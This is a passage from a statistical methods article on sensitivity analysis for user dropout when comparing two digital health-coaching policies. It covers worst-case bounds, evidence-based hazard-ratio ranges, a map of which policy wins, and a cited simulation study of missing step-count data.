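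The gap between the limits is 0.66, the share of users who left, so it narrows with less dropout but not with a larger cohort. After four weeks, when 668 users remain, the limits are 0.41 and 0.74.

An extra assumption can narrow the range without fixing the link at a single value. If responders leave no faster than other users, they can't be more common among leavers than among stayers, so the upper limit falls from 0.93 to 0.79.

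Worst-case bounds seldom show which of two policies is better when dropout is heavy. If benefits can be anywhere from 0 to 1, policy A's true average could be between 0.14 and 0.86, and policy B's between 0.24 and 0.94. If each policy had lost only 10% of its users, with the same averages among those who stayed, A's average would be at most 0.55 and B's at least 0.72, so B would be better whatever benefit the leavers got. In Goldberg and colleagues' trial, where more than half of the app group was missing, assigning every missing person the worst change observed reversed the direction of the effect.

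### Choosing a range from evidence

A useful range excludes links that the evidence makes unlikely. The Pavia weight-loss study is a reasonable source for the lower end, since it estimated a hazard ratio of 0.56 with an interval down to 0.32. The range should include the Brighten figure of 0.78 and a ratio of 1, which means no link. The upper end has to be above 1 because some people leave satisfied. The reciprocal of 0.78, 1.28, is a modest choice and is close to the upper limit for symptom improvement in the study of the Ash chatbot.

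These ratios compare different kinds of groups, so they need a common scale. If improvers and non-improvers are the top and bottom halves of a normal distribution, their averages are about 1.6 standard deviations apart, and a ratio of 0.78 between them is about 0.86 per standard deviation. In a cohort of two equally common types, the types are two standard deviations apart, so a ratio of 0.78 between them is 0.88 per standard deviation.

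The figures also describe improvement rather than benefit, so the ratio for benefit may be closer to 1 or on the other side of it. A developer with a randomised control group can see how much of the variation in outcomes occurs without coaching and, if that share is large, widen the range on the positive side.

Experts can help set the range where studies are lacking. *Semi-Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for Trials with Irregular and Informative Assessment Times* (2022) bases its range directly on specialists' knowledge, acknowledges that the range may be wide, and suggests developing methods that use interviews with participants. A coaching company could ask clinicians what share of people who quit in the first month were making progress, and convert the highest and lowest answers into hazard ratios. It should do this before running the policies, since a developer who already knows the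 tipping point may be tempted to choose a range that excludes it.

### A map of which policy wins

The average over everyone who enrolled in A or B depends on two unknowns, the link and how much of their gain leavers keep. The map shows B's average minus A's after twelve weeks, so positive numbers mean B is better. Half of B's users get a benefit of 0.9 and the rest get nothing. The dropout hazards of these two groups change from row to row, but are always set so that 30% of B's users remain. A needs no link because all of its users benefit equally.

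| Hazard ratio, B's responders to others | Leavers keep 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | +0.086 | +0.059 | +0.032 | +0.005 | −0.023 | −0.050 |
| 0.56 | +0.045 | +0.026 | +0.007 | −0.012 | −0.031 | −0.050 |
| 0.78 | +0.017 | +0.004 | −0.010 | −0.023 | −0.037 | −0.050 |
| 1.00 | −0.004 | −0.013 | −0.023 | −0.032 | −0.041 | −0.050 |
| 1.28 | −0.025 | −0.030 | −0.035 | −0.040 | −0.045 | −0.050 |

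B is better in the upper left, where its responders stay and people who leave lose most of their gain. In the original comparison, the ratio was 0.25, and B was better as long as people who left kept less than 67% of their gain. That limit falls to 47% at a ratio of 0.56 and to 25% at 0.78. Above about 0.95, A is better however much they keep.

The map is more informative if it shows the size of each difference and not only the winner. At a ratio of 0.78 with 20% kept, for example, B leads by 0.004, which no developer should act on. If the simulation has random noise, the map should also mark the cells where the difference is too small to distinguish from zero.

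### Re-evaluating or retraining

The map re-evaluates two finished policies. This is the right test for a coach that already exists, because its rules will stay the same whatever the true link is. It also takes little compute, since nothing has to be retrained.

Retraining at each setting answers a design question: would a developer who believed in a different link have built a different coach? Suppose that training amounts to choosing A or B, and that leavers keep 40% of their gain. Training at a ratio of 0.32 selects B, and training at 1.00 selects A. Testing each choice under both ratios gives these enrolled-user averages:

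| | Tested at 0.32 | Tested at 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.32 (selects B) | 0.317 | 0.262 |
| Trained at 1.00 (selects A) | 0.285 | 0.285 |

A developer who retrained at each ratio and reported only the matching score would publish 0.317 and 0.285. Both figures are valid only if the training simulator had the right link. The other two cells show the penalty for training with the wrong link, which is 0.032 for A if the true ratio is 0.32, and 0.023 for B if it is 1.00.

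Two training runs of a real reinforcement-learning coach can produce different policies even under identical settings, so the developer needs several runs at each end of the range before attributing a difference to the link. Retraining can also change the link itself if the new policy prompts strong responders more often and wears them out. The procedure therefore records the hazard ratio separately for each policy.

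### When the winner changes inside the range

If one policy performs best across the plausible range, the developer can choose it without knowing the link. Between A and B, the best policy changes, so a reader could object that the analysis has settled nothing.

The analysis hasn't settled which policy is better, but the map shows what evidence could. If leavers keep at least two-thirds of their gain, policy A is better at every ratio in the range, so a follow-up of people who left, with a randomised control group, could settle the choice without any estimate of the link. If leavers keep nothing, the choice depends on whether the ratio is below 0.95, and the developer would need to study who leaves. Following up the leavers first is therefore the better use of money.

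A developer who has to choose now can compare the largest losses on the map, which are 0.050 for choosing B when A is better and 0.086 for choosing A when B is better. A developer who wants to limit the worst loss would choose B. One who thinks that most people leave after learning to manage alone would reasonably choose A, and the map shows that the choice depends on this belief.

The objection is stronger against ranges that nobody has justified. In *Sensitivity Analyses for Missing in Repeatedly Measured Outcome Data*, Troendle, Sur and colleagues (2025) simulated a step-count trial like Step-It-Up, which compares two kinds of remote coaching for Black women with overweight or obesity. They shifted the missing weekly counts up or down by as much as two residual standard deviations, a limit they call arbitrary. For each simulated trial, they found how far they could shift the counts in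 each direction before the result of the significance test changed.

In one scenario, coaching tailored to the participant's neighbourhood truly added 1,000 steps a day, 21% of the counts were missing, and dropout was MAR. The main analysis was essentially unbiased and detected the effect in 85% of trials, but its conclusion held on average only for shifts of up to about 0.65 standard deviations. Anyone who required it to hold for shifts of up to two standard deviations would have rejected most of these correct results.

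Varying the missing data protected against false claims. When the coaching had no effect, at most 4.3% of simulated trials found a benefit that stayed significant across any of the intervals around zero. This held even in a scenario where dropout was MNAR and the main analysis alone gave false positives 14% of the time. Troendle and colleagues' smallest interval extended only half a standard deviation in each direction, so even a fairly narrow range can catch some false positives.
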